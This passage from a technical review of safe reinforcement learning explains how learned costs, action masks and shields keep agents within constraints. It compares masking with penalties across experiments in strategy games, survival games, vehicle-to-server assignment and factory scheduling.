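*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes simpler alternatives. One spreads the return equally over all the steps, so a step gets high credit only if it keeps appearing in good episodes. Another fits the steps' rewards to the return using random subsets of each episode. This needs less computation than using every step but is less accurate.

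All these methods need episodes with different outcomes. If an agent has received only rejections, a predictor learns to output "rejected" at every step, so its prediction never changes. Learned credit therefore solves the second difficulty but not the first.

### RLSF: copying the verdict to every step

RUDDER works with a numerical return, but a reviewer often gives only a yes or no. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which learns a cost function from such verdicts. An evaluator watches an episode divided into segments and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. A segment can be as long as the whole episode. RLSF assumes that each action in each state is either safe or unsafe in itself, and that the designer knows the threshold on the number of unsafe steps.

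The probability that a segment is safe is then the product of the probabilities that each of its steps is safe. Chirra and colleagues avoid fitting this product directly because it becomes tiny in long segments, which makes training unstable. For example, 1,000 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe give a product of 0.00004. Instead, they copy each segment's label to all of its steps and train a network to predict the label of a single step. A step gets a cost of 1 if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

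This can assign costs to harmless steps. If every courier route began with the same action, such as starting the engine, RLSF would classify that action as unsafe, because five of the six random routes are labeled unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned cost can be too high but never too low, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets the true one. However, the policy can be too cautious. In one simulated driving task, raising the threshold to compensate improved the agent's return, but raising it too far loses the guarantee.

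The experiments with RLSF covered 11 benchmark tasks and three highway scenarios. With one label per episode, a simulated running robot exceeded its speed limit in only 0.06% of steps. It earned 2,113 points on average, compared with 2,787 for the best run of an agent that knew the true cost. But RLSF used one label per episode in only seven of the benchmark tasks, where the constraint limited the agent's position or speed. The other four had small obstacles that the agent touched only briefly, so they needed a label for every step. The highway scenarios also needed a label for every step, because the untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have been marked unsafe. A script that knew the true cost supplied all the labels, so the experiments don't show how human labeling errors would affect RLSF.

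### TraCeS: a product of per-step credits

Low and colleagues designed TraCeS, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, for cases where the designer knows neither the cost nor its threshold. The evaluator accepts or rejects an episode or a prefix. A network reads the episode step by step, keeps a summary of what has happened so far, and outputs a credit between 0 and 1 for each step. The product of the credits up to some step is the predicted probability that the constraint still holds:

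P(no violation up to step T) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Training adjusts the network until these products match the verdicts. Suppose the predicted probabilities after four successive steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.19 and 0.19. The credits are then 0.98, 0.99, 0.20 and 1.00, so the third step accounts for nearly all the risk. The fourth step gets a credit of 1 because it didn't lower the probability, even though the episode has probably failed by then.

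No credit exceeds 1, so the predicted probability can never rise. This treats violations as permanent, so TraCeS would suit a latency limit but not the art gallery problem, where violations can be repaired.

The policy constraint is that the evaluator should accept at least a fraction d of episodes. Low and colleagues set d to 0.9. To get costs that add up, they define the cost of a step as −log pₜ and require that

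average of (−log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log p_T) ≤ −log d

For d = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.105. The problem is now a standard CMDP with a known threshold, so Proximal Policy Optimization with a learned multiplier can train the agent. The policy also receives the network's summary as an input, because the cost of a step depends on what came before it.

The version with logarithms is stricter than the original constraint, because the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average. Suppose most episodes have a predicted acceptance probability of 1 and the rest have 0.01. The original constraint would allow about 10% of all episodes to be in the second group, while the version with logarithms allows only 2.3%. This gives some protection against errors in the estimates, but it can't guarantee safety if the network predicts a high acceptance probability for episodes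 that would be rejected.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks, with a hidden rule that rejected an episode once its total cost exceeded 25. A script labelled episode prefixes every 20 steps in eight tasks and every 5 steps in the other four. TraCeS's final cost, averaged over eight training runs, was below 25 in all 12 tasks. A simpler network that estimated the cost and threshold separately achieved this in five tasks. An agent given the true cost and threshold, and trained with a learned multiplier, achieved it in seven. Oscillations in the multiplier probably explain some of its failures. TraCeS's caution often reduced its reward, which in one running task was 21% lower than that of the agent given the true cost and threshold.

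RLSF could run on eight of the tasks and stayed below the limit in seven, often by a wide margin. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF in six tasks and needed fewer labelled episodes in six.

The results are much weaker with a single verdict at the end of each episode. Low and colleagues gave TraCeS 5,000 such verdicts in four tasks. The average cost was 16.6 and 6.2 in two of them, but 26.6 in a third and 50.8 in the running task, twice the limit. With verdicts every 20 steps, 1,000 labelled episodes kept the running robot's cost at 21.3, but each episode was 1,000 steps long, so they contained about 50,000 verdicts. Prefix verdicts are therefore worth collecting when they are easy to obtain, and final verdicts alone are unlikely to match the main results.

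Wrong labels also matter. In another test with 1,000 labelled episodes and four tasks, the script reversed some of the verdicts at random:

| Task | Cost, no errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

TraCeS was robust to moderate noise on three of the tasks, as Low and colleagues claim, but Hopper, a one-legged robot, exceeded the limit with only 5% of the labels wrong. In a small study with a human reviewer, 66.7% of TraCeS's episodes were acceptable, compared with 50% of RLSF's. Each method had only three training runs, with 100 labelled episodes per run, which is too few to rank them reliably.

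In the main experiments, the network had also trained on recorded episodes before the agent started learning, so it had already seen both acceptances and rejections. Without this pretraining, TraCeS still met the limit in all four tasks tested, usually with less reward. A project whose agent almost never succeeds at first would have more reason to collect such recordings.

The three methods need different information and fail in different ways:

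| Method | Feedback | Credit for a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | A number for each episode | Change in the predicted return | Credit is relative to the current policy |
| RLSF | A yes or no for each segment, plus a known threshold | How often the step occurs in unsafe segments | Harmless steps get costs when they often accompany violations |
| TraCeS | A yes or no for each episode or prefix | Fall in the predicted probability of acceptance | Cannot represent a violation that the agent later repairs |

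RLSF also has difficulty when no single step is unsafe. In the server example, whether a slow placement is safe depends on earlier placements. RLSF could handle this only if the state recorded the latency used so far, whereas TraCeS can learn to track that latency in its summary.

### When a learned cost misleads

A learned cost can predict the verdicts well and still place the fault at the wrong step. In the TraCeS experiments, the learned cost typically peaked near the step at which the hidden total cost passed 25, although every earlier unit of cost contributed just as much to the violation, and avoiding any one of them would have postponed it. An engineer who reads the peak as the cause of the failure may therefore try to fix the wrong step. Low and colleagues present the learned costs as a training signal and don't claim to recover the true ones.

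The estimates can also go out of date. A network that has learned from clumsy early episodes may misjudge more skilful ones later, and training against it can push the agent towards episodes that it wrongly accepts. Both RLSF and TraCeS therefore request new labels as the policy changes. RLSF selects episodes with states it has not seen before, and TraCeS selects those whose estimated cost is most uncertain. Neither rule would select a familiar-looking episode for which the network's estimate is wrong but has low uncertainty. A designer can look for such errors by sending the evaluator a random sample of the episodes that the network accepts and counting how many the evaluator rejects.

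## Building an action mask and training through it

A penalty can only teach an agent about violations that happen during training, whereas an action mask can prevent them from the first episode.

### From scores to masked probabilities

A policy network usually outputs one score for each action. With a mask, every step of an episode works like this:

1. Work out which actions the mask allows in the current state.
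2. Replace the score of every other action with a large negative number, such as −10⁸.
3. Exponentiate the scores and divide by their sum, as usual. The forbidden actions get a probability of practically zero, and the probabilities of the allowed ones sum to 1.
4. Draw an action from these probabilities.
5. Use the same masked probabilities when updating the policy.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four actions whose scores are all 1, so that each has a probability of 0.25. If the agent takes the first action and gets a return of 1, REINFORCE changes the four scores in proportion to

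(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

The entry for the chosen action is 1 minus its probability, and each other entry is minus that action's probability. If a mask forbids the third action, the remaining three have a probability of 0.33 each, and the update becomes

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The forbidden action's score stays the same, so the agent learns nothing about that action, not even that it is bad. The mask therefore normally has to stay in place after training.

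Proximal Policy Optimization uses each batch of episodes for several updates, so the program has to store the mask for every step and apply it again in each update. Other algorithms learn a value for each action instead of a probability, and estimate it partly from the best action in the next state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this must be the best allowed action. If the mask forbids every action, all the scores become −10⁸ and the actions get equal probabilities. The program then picks a forbidden action at random and reports no error, so it needs an explicit check for an empty mask.

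### Why the masked update is correct

The policy gradient theorem, which justifies updates like REINFORCE's, applies to policies whose probabilities are differentiable functions of the network's parameters. To prove that the theorem also applies to masked policies, Huang and Ontañón treat the mask as the network's final layer. In any given state, this layer either passes a score through unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are too.

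It doesn't justify sampling with the mask and then computing the update from the unmasked probabilities, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. In their example every allowed action earns 1, so there is nothing to learn, and the correct updates average zero over the three allowed actions. The naive updates average

(0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083)

They keep lowering the score of an action that the agent never takes. With negative returns, like the courier's, they would keep raising that score.

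This happens because a constant added to every return cancels out only if the probabilities in the update sum to 1 over the actions the agent might take. Here the unmasked probabilities of the three allowed actions sum to only 0.75. An exact baseline would remove the error, but a learned baseline is never exact. When Huang and Ontañón tried naive masking with Proximal Policy Optimization, the policy changed far more from one update to the next than with any other method they tested.

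### The exact mask and its guarantee

The procedure works with any rule for allowing actions. An exact mask allows an action if and only if a feasible completion still exists after it. If at least one feasible completion exists at the start, and the designer's model of the environment is right, every episode under this mask is feasible:

- At the start, the first action of the feasible completion is allowed, so the agent has something to choose.
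- After any allowed action, a feasible completion exists by definition, so the same argument applies to the next step.
- After the last step, the only completion left is the episode itself, which must therefore be feasible.

The argument doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned, so it holds from the first random episode. The mask also never blocks an action that can still lead to a feasible episode, so the best feasible policy is still available to the agent.

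With no lateness allowed, the courier's exact mask leaves only route CBA, so the agent has nothing to learn. If the employer tolerates 1 unit of total lateness in every episode, routes ABC, ACB, CAB and CBA qualify, and the mask only has to block B as the first stop. The agent never tries BAC or BCA, and it learns to take ABC, the shortest of the four, from the route lengths alone.

In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) use a feasibility model that classifies an action as feasible if it breaks no limit now and if, from every state it might lead to, some policy can avoid all later violations. If the agent can choose only feasible actions, the policies available to it are exactly those that meet the constraint. The problem becomes an unconstrained one with the same best return, and the designer has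 no multiplier to tune.

Their result covers problems with a limit on the cost of each single step. When the whole cost arrives at the last step, such a limit is the same as a limit on every episode. The result doesn't extend to limits on the average cost. If the courier's average lateness must not exceed 0.5, the best policy takes ABC half the time, so the mask has to allow A as the first stop, and then it can't prevent the courier from taking ABC every day.

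In practice, a designer may be able to verify only some of the safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues also prove the guarantee for this case. Their safety function may reject a safe action but never approves an unsafe one, and each approved action must lead to a state in which the function approves at least one action. Without this second requirement, the agent could reach a state where the mask blocks every action.

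These guarantees depend on the model. If the courier's mask used a travel time of 1 from A to C instead of 3, it would allow A as the first stop, and the parcel for C would be late. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that includes everything the real system might do, even if it also includes things that never happen. The agent's observations must also be accurate to within known error bounds.

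### Shields: masks computed from a specification

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the mask automatically. The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment might do. A program then treats the task as a game between the agent and the environment and solves it backwards. It marks as lost every state that breaks a rule, then every state in which all available actions could lead to a lost state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The resulting mask, called a shield, blocks every action that could lead to a lost state.

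Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, but from 94 they would fill the tank. The program derived the 93-litre limit, which is not in the rules, by solving a game with 602 states.

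An end-of-episode constraint fits this scheme if the state includes everything that the final check uses. The rule-breaking states are then the final states that fail the check, and the backward pass finds the dead ends. For the courier with no lateness allowed, the pass first marks the five late routes. It then marks the prefixes AB, AC, BA, BC and CA, because each leads only to a late route, and finally A and B, which leaves only C, CB and CBA.

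Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. A coarser abstraction is consistent with more environments, so its shield is more restrictive. Krasowski and colleagues consider the method practical only for small, discrete state spaces because the construction time grows exponentially. However, the abstraction can be much smaller than the real environment because it only has to describe what matters for the rules. For example, the tank's abstraction leaves out the heater, even though the agent is learning to reduce the heater's energy use.

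A shield can also act after the agent has chosen an action, replacing it if it is unsafe. This works even with a policy that has finished training. If the agent ranks its preferred actions, the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one. During training, the program can either penalise the rejected action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Neither option ensures that the agent stops proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

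### When outcomes are random

If chance affects the outcome, a mask that guarantees feasibility can allow an action only if the agent can still finish feasibly after every possible result. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this may block most actions, because even a tiny risk rules an action out. A designer may prefer to accept a small probability of violation, but then the mask's two guarantees conflict.

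Suppose there is fog on half of mornings. In any weather, the courier can take a shortcut and be late or take a longer road and be on time. The limit permits lateness in at most half of episodes. A courier who takes the shortcut only in fog meets this limit, and so does one who takes it only on clear days. If the mask allows the shortcut in all weather, the courier may be late every day. If it blocks the shortcut in fog or on clear days, it rules out at least one of these policies. Heck and colleagues use an example like this to prove that, for any risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every policy that meets it.

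They propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield is built on the assumption that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in the situations that chance did not lead to. It blocks the shortcut in both kinds of weather, and in the experiments such shields allowed no more than classical ones. An optimistic shield is built on the assumption that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in those situations, so it allows the shortcut in both kinds of weather and the courier can always be late. A third option is to commit in advance, for example by allowing the shortcut only in fog. Heck and colleagues build shields this way from records of past episodes, adding one permission at a time as long as the limit still holds. New permissions may take effect only between episodes, because adding them during an episode can break the guarantee.

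Simpler shields use only the current state. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks that the agent can keep the probability of a violation over a fixed number of future steps below a threshold. If no action is safe enough, it allows actions that are close to the safest. This shield doesn't account for the risk the agent has already taken, which can add up. An agent that takes a 4% risk at each of 20 steps always stays below a 5% threshold, but has a 56% chance of at least one violation.

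Designers often have to estimate the probabilities from data. An action with a true risk of 10% has no failures in 20 trials about 12% of the time, and its estimated risk is then zero. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shields built from such raw estimates did not guarantee that the limit would be met. Shields built from ranges of plausible probabilities guaranteed this with high confidence, but they were overly strict when there were few samples.

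### Continuous actions: mask, replace or project

When an action is a number, such as a throttle setting, there is no list of scores to mask. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep such actions safe. Masking maps the agent's whole range onto the safe range. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Replacement substitutes another safe action, which may be random or come from a fail-safe controller. Suppose the throttle runs from 0 to 10 and settings from 3 to 7 are safe:

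| Proposed setting | Masking | Projection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.6 | 7 | A random setting from 3 to 7, or the fail-safe one |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4 | 4 |

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three methods prevented every violation, while unprotected agents still committed some after training had converged. In the drone task, replacement with random safe actions earned the most reward on average. Projection pushed many actions to the edge of the safe range, which often left few safe actions at the next step, and small numerical errors sometimes left it without a solution. Penalizing the agent for each intervention improved both replacement and projection, raising their reward above the unprotected agents' average.

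The comparison puts masking at a disadvantage because the mask could represent only box-shaped safe sets, with a separate range for each part of the action. A drone's safe thrust on one rotor depends on the thrust of the other, so a box has to leave out many safe combinations. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) develops masks for any convex set, meaning one without holes or dents. Its ray mask shrinks the full action range towards the centre of the safe set until the edge of the range matches the edge of the safe set in every direction. The shrinking doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so the policy gradient needs no correction. Its generator mask maps a cube onto the safe set and lets the agent choose a point in the cube.

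These masks changed the ranking. In a task where an agent must go around an obstacle to reach a goal, the average return was 19 with the generator mask and −20 with the ray mask, compared with −60 for replacement and −71 without protection. A walking robot with a shared power limit for its motors scored 1,942 with the ray mask and 235 with replacement, although the ray mask's scores varied widely. In two drone tasks, masking and replacement performed about equally. Replacement is therefore a reasonable choice when the safe set is hard to describe, but its advantage in the earlier comparison may have come largely from the crude mask used there.

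Convex masks still can't represent a choice between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, because the unsafe actions lie in between. Theile and colleagues' method, action mapping, can handle this case. One network learns to turn points in a fixed range into feasible actions. For example, points from −1 to 0 might become safe left turns and points from 0 to 1 safe right turns. Training uses queries to the feasibility model and aims to make the network produce all feasible actions equally often. A second network learns which point to choose in each state to earn the most reward. Because the first network is an approximation, it can still output an infeasible action. Theile and colleagues aim for faster learning and do not promise that the agent will always meet the constraint.

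### What a mask costs

To build a mask, the designer has to know the rules and enough about the environment to predict the result of each action. This is why the solar plant's salt temperature needed a penalty instead of a mask.

The mask also takes computing time at every step, both in training and in use. With a list of actions, the program normally has to check each one, whereas replacement needs only one safe alternative. For an end-of-episode constraint, a single check may require searching through many possible completions. If a schedule takes 40 steps with 20 possible actions at each, and a check takes a tenth of a second, one episode needs 80 seconds of checking and 1,000 training episodes need about 22 hours. In small problems, the designer can compute the allowed actions for every state in advance. For continuous actions, the computing time also depends on the masking method. In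 the walking task, training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as unprotected training, and training with the ray mask took 2.7 times as long. A third mask, which cut off the unsafe part of the policy's probability distribution, took about 170 times as long.

The remaining drawback is excessive caution. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stays at the side of the road forever because that is the only behaviour its safety function can verify. A small safety margin can have the same effect. If the courier's dispatcher adds 10% to every travel time, the estimate for the trip to C becomes 3.3 units, and the mask forbids all three first stops even though the route CBA meets every deadline.

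A milder case is harder to notice. In the server example, one slow server and four fast ones add 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 milliseconds, within the network's limit of 10. If the designer enters 2 milliseconds instead of 1 for each fast server to be safe, the mask calculates 12 and blocks every slow server. It still allows five fast ones, so training runs normally and every episode is feasible. But if slow servers are cheaper, the agent overspends in every episode, and the training data doesn't show this because the agent never tries a slow server. The designer can find such errors by listing all solutions to a few small problems and checking whether the mask blocks any feasible ones.

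## What experiments show when masks and penalties are compared

A mask takes knowledge and computing time that a penalty doesn't need. Huang and Ontañón measured the benefit of using a mask in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent commands a base and a worker. It earns 1 point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to the base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

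An order has eight parts, including the cell of the unit that should act, the type of action and its direction. Usually only two cells contain a unit the agent can command, so a random choice of cell is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization for 500,000 steps, with four runs for each setting. Some agents had a mask. The others could give any order and lost a fixed number of points, possibly zero, for each invalid one. Their average returns at the end of training were:

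| Map | Mask | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

These returns evidently leave out the penalties. With a penalty of 1 on the largest map, the agent still gave about 50 orders per episode to invalid cells, and counting the penalties would have put its return near −50.

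On the smallest map, the agent trained with a penalty of 0.01 eventually matched the masked agent, but it needed 14% of the training steps to reach a return of 40, compared with 9% with the mask. On the three larger maps, none of the penalties produced an average return above 1.

### Why the penalties failed

The size of the penalty explains much of the result on the 4×4 map. An untrained agent picks an invalid cell in seven steps out of eight, so a penalty of 1 takes away about 175 points in a 200-step episode, while harvesting everything within easy reach earns only 40. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent loses less than 2 points.

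The size of the penalty can't explain the failures on the larger maps, where even a penalty of 0.01 failed. At that rate, an untrained agent on the 24×24 map loses only about 2 points per episode. By the end of training, most of the penalised agents chose almost no invalid cells, but they hadn't learned to harvest. An agent can avoid every penalty by selecting the base at each step and ordering it to do nothing.

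Agents without a mask also took much longer to find a reward. Huang and Ontañón write that an agent with a penalty of 0.01 on the 10×10 map spent 3.43% of its training before its first reward. Their results table gives that figure for a penalty of 1, and 1.57%, or about 7,900 steps, for a penalty of 0.01. Masked agents needed 250 to 400 steps on every map. The penalised agents still had most of their 500,000 training steps left after the first reward, so their problem was more likely that rewards stayed too rare to learn from than that the first one came late.

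The mask in this experiment covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so the agent could still order a worker to harvest from an empty cell. Removing most of the invalid orders was enough, which is encouraging for designers who can't write a complete mask. Map size still mattered, however, as masked agents took 9% of training to reach a return of 40 on the smallest map and 18% on the largest.

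Masking also worked better than a penalty in *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025). An agent that scheduled tasks on an assembly line did not converge to the best policy when it received a negative reward for infeasible actions, but with a mask it found an optimal solution within 400 training episodes.

### Valid action suppression

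Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found that training without a mask can make an agent less likely to choose an action even in states where it is valid. Suppose a delivery drone can try to dock at any step, but docking only works at a charger. Early in training, before the drone has reached a charger, every attempt wastes a step, so the updates lower the score for docking in mid-air. The same network parameters produce the scores in every state, so the score for docking at a charger falls too. When the drone does reach a charger, it is unlikely to try docking.

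Their theorem covers policies that compute the score of action a in state s as φ(s)·w_a, where φ(s) is a list of numbers that describe the state and w_a is a list of weights for that action. All n actions start with equal probability. The theorem requires two conditions:

- In every state the agent visits, a is invalid and is worth less than the best valid action by some positive margin.
- The description of an unvisited state s*, where a is valid, resembles those of the visited states closely enough that κ, defined below, is positive at every update.

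The quantity κ is the amount by which one update lowers the score of a in s*:

κ = η φ(s*) · E[ π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s) ]

Here η is the step size and E is the average over visited states. A(s, a) is the advantage, meaning how much better or worse a is than the policy's average choice in s. It is negative for an invalid action. If K is the sum of κ over all updates so far, then

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

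The proof uses the fact that each update's changes to the actions' scores add up to zero. Because the exponential function is convex, the sum of the exponentiated scores then can't fall below its starting value, so the probability of action a shrinks at least as fast as its exponentiated score. For the drone, K = 5 reduces the probability of docking from 10% to at most 0.07%, or about one attempt in 1,500 steps at a charger.

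Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay as exponential in the number of updates, which is accurate as long as κ stays roughly constant. But κ contains π(a | s), which falls as the agent stops trying the action in the states it visits, so later updates do less damage and the decay slows. The theorem also treats the state descriptions as fixed, whereas a deep network changes them during training.

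Suppression doesn't require an explicit penalty, because a wasted step is already worse than a useful one. Adding a penalty makes the advantage more negative, which increases κ. This may partly explain why the largest penalty did worst on every map in the strategy game.

Entropy regularisation, a common way to keep an agent exploring, rewards policies that spread their probability over many actions. According to Zabounidis and colleagues, it can't prevent suppression because it has no direct effect on states the agent hasn't visited. It opposes the decline in an action's probability only once the agent reaches such a state, when that probability is already small. A mask prevents suppression because an action's score isn't updated in states where the mask forbids that action.

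### How much suppression costs

Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents with and without a mask in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which usually only 5 to 8 are valid. To descend to the next floor, the agent must stand on a ladder and have killed eight monsters on the current floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending when it was possible fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, it remained between about 0.5 and 1. In a task with a series of rooms, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

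The unmasked agents eventually recovered, so the mask's benefit in these experiments was mostly faster learning. After a billion steps in Craftax, the largest network had an average return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simplified version of the game, it did slightly better without the mask (19.2 versus 18.9). On the room task, agents with and without a mask came close to the maximum return, but a medium-sized network needed 29% of its training to get there without a mask and 16% with one.

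Training time probably explains much of the contrast with the strategy game, since 500,000 steps are one two-thousandth of a billion. Waiting for an unmasked agent to recover is practical in a fast simulator but usually not on a physical robot.

The Craftax results don't directly compare masks with penalties, because an invalid action in Craftax does nothing and carries no penalty. But they show that an unmasked agent can have trouble even without an excessive penalty.

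### Losing the mask after training

Some masks depend on information that only a simulator can supply. An agent may then have to work without its mask in actual use.

Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents. The average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the 4×4 map and to 17.4 on the 24×24 map. On the largest map, the agent gave about 150 orders per episode to invalid cells, out of at most 200 orders. This is still much better than choosing cells at random, which would pick an invalid one more than 99% of the time, and better than any penalised agent on that map. The base and the worker tend to occupy the same few cells in every episode, so training with the mask had probably raised the scores of those cells.

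When the mask was removed in Craftax, the average return fell to −0.9, which is what an agent would get by losing nine health points, at 0.1 each, and achieving nothing. Zabounidis and colleagues found that a masked network develops very similar internal representations of states where an action is valid and states where it isn't. While the mask is in place, the network doesn't need to distinguish them.

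Their remedy is a validity classifier. It adds one output per action to the network, which predicts whether that action is valid in the current state. During training, the true mask supplies the correct answers. In use, the agent can mask every action whose predicted probability of being valid is below 50%. These were the average returns in Craftax over four runs:

| Network | No mask at any time | True mask | True mask, with classifier | True mask in training, none in use | Classifier's mask in use |
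|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | −0.9 | 28.6 |
| Medium | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | −0.9 | 36.4 |
| Large | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | −0.9 | 43.2 |

The classifier clearly prevents the collapse. Its other claimed benefit, a higher return even when the true mask is available, appeared in Craftax only with the largest network. With predicted masks, the two larger networks did no better than agents that had never had a mask. If the true mask won't be available when the agent is deployed, training with it may therefore improve the final return little, although it still avoids the long period of suppression.

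The classifier predicted validity correctly about 99% of the time. With 43 actions, that still means an average of 0.43 errors per step, so it matters which actions the errors affect. During training, Zabounidis and colleagues give more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. A version without this weighting scored 21.2 with predicted masks on the largest network, less than half the score of the weighted version.

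A predicted mask also doesn't guarantee that the constraint will be met, because it can wrongly allow an action. In Craftax, this error wastes a step, but it breaks the constraint if the action leads to a missed deadline or an overloaded server.

### Assigning vehicles to servers

Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, compared a mask with a penalty on a simulated highway. Vehicles send computing tasks to servers beside the road, and the agent must assign each task to a server with enough processor capacity, memory and disk space. An invalid assignment changes nothing, but the unmasked agent receives a fixed penalty for it. Both agents used the same network and settings, and each had five training runs.

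| | Mask | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until the reward levelled off | About 500,000 | About 900,000 |
| Final reward per episode | About 280 | 240 to 250 |
| Invalid choices at their peak | 0% | Nearly 65% |
| Invalid choices after training | 0% | About 3% |

This penalty worked far better than the ones in the strategy game, perhaps because the agent only had to choose among a few servers. Part of the remaining gap in reward may exist only because the penalised agent's reward includes its penalties. But an error rate of 3% is high for a requirement that applies to every episode. If an episode has 50 decisions and errors are independent, 78% of episodes contain at least one error.

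The penalised agent did better under conditions it hadn't met in training. Sayegh and colleagues trained both agents with two to five servers, then divided the same total capacity among more servers, leaving less room on each. With up to six servers, the masked agent placed a slightly larger share of the tasks. From seven servers on, its share dropped sharply, while the penalised agent's declined gradually. The same happened when they added vehicles.

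They attribute this to what each agent had learned. They estimated how much each input influenced the agents' decisions, and inputs related to feasibility, such as free capacity, accounted for 60% of the total influence in the penalised agent and 52% in the masked one. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is small and varied between runs, and they didn't test whether changing the agents' reliance on these inputs would change their robustness.

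If the mask stays on and uses current capacities, it still blocks every overloaded server under the new conditions. The masked agent's weakness must then come from how it chooses among the permitted servers, for example by filling a server that a later task will need. A designer who expects conditions to change should test a masked agent outside its training range, even if its mask remains correct there.

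### Scheduling with machine breakdowns

Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, studied factory schedules in which machines break down at random. They trained two agents for five million steps on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines. One agent had a mask, while the other had none and the program replaced its invalid actions with random valid ones. The masked agent's reward rose steadily. The unmasked agent's reward fluctuated and ended lower.

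The experiment left out a penalty by design, partly because a penalty would have lowered the unmasked agent's reward and made the mask look better than it was. The result therefore measures how masking compares with random replacement. It comes from a single problem and is reported only as training curves.

They also compared their masked agents with 12 simple scheduling rules, such as starting the job with the shortest next operation. The agents' schedules finished 3% sooner than the average rule's on small problems and 1.1% sooner on large ones. They finished less than 1% sooner than those of the best rule for each small problem, and on problems with 50 jobs and 15 machines, one rule beat the agent by about 1.5%. All the rules chose from the same valid actions as the agent, so these differences reflect the agent's decisions rather than its mask.

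The agent in this study receives a reward only at the last step of the episode, equal to minus the finishing time. Lassoued and colleagues found that this worked better than rewarding machine use at every step. This is a good sign for combining a mask with delayed feedback, although the feedback here concerned the objective and the mask handled the constraints.

They also propose training the policy itself to learn which actions are invalid, by adding a term to the training objective that penalises the total probability of invalid actions in each state, whether or not the agent tries them. If four actions have equal probability and the third is invalid, a gradient step of size 1 on this term lowers the third score by 0.19 and raises each of the others by 0.06. The agent should need to try fewer invalid actions than it would with an ordinary penalty. However, the term lowers the scores of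 invalid actions in the states the agent visits, so it could bring back valid action suppression. The classifier in Craftax carries less risk of this because its predictions are separate from the policy's scores. The comparison of training curves doesn't cover this method.

### When checking an action is expensive

In all these experiments, a program could list the valid actions almost instantly. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, consider cases where most of the computation goes into finding the mask, such as when checking a building's design requires a long simulation. They object to penalties here because a penalty mixes information about validity with information about reward. Rewards can be noisy, so the agent needs many samples of them, but in their setting an action that is invalid in some state is always invalid, so one failed attempt should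 be enough to rule it out in that state.

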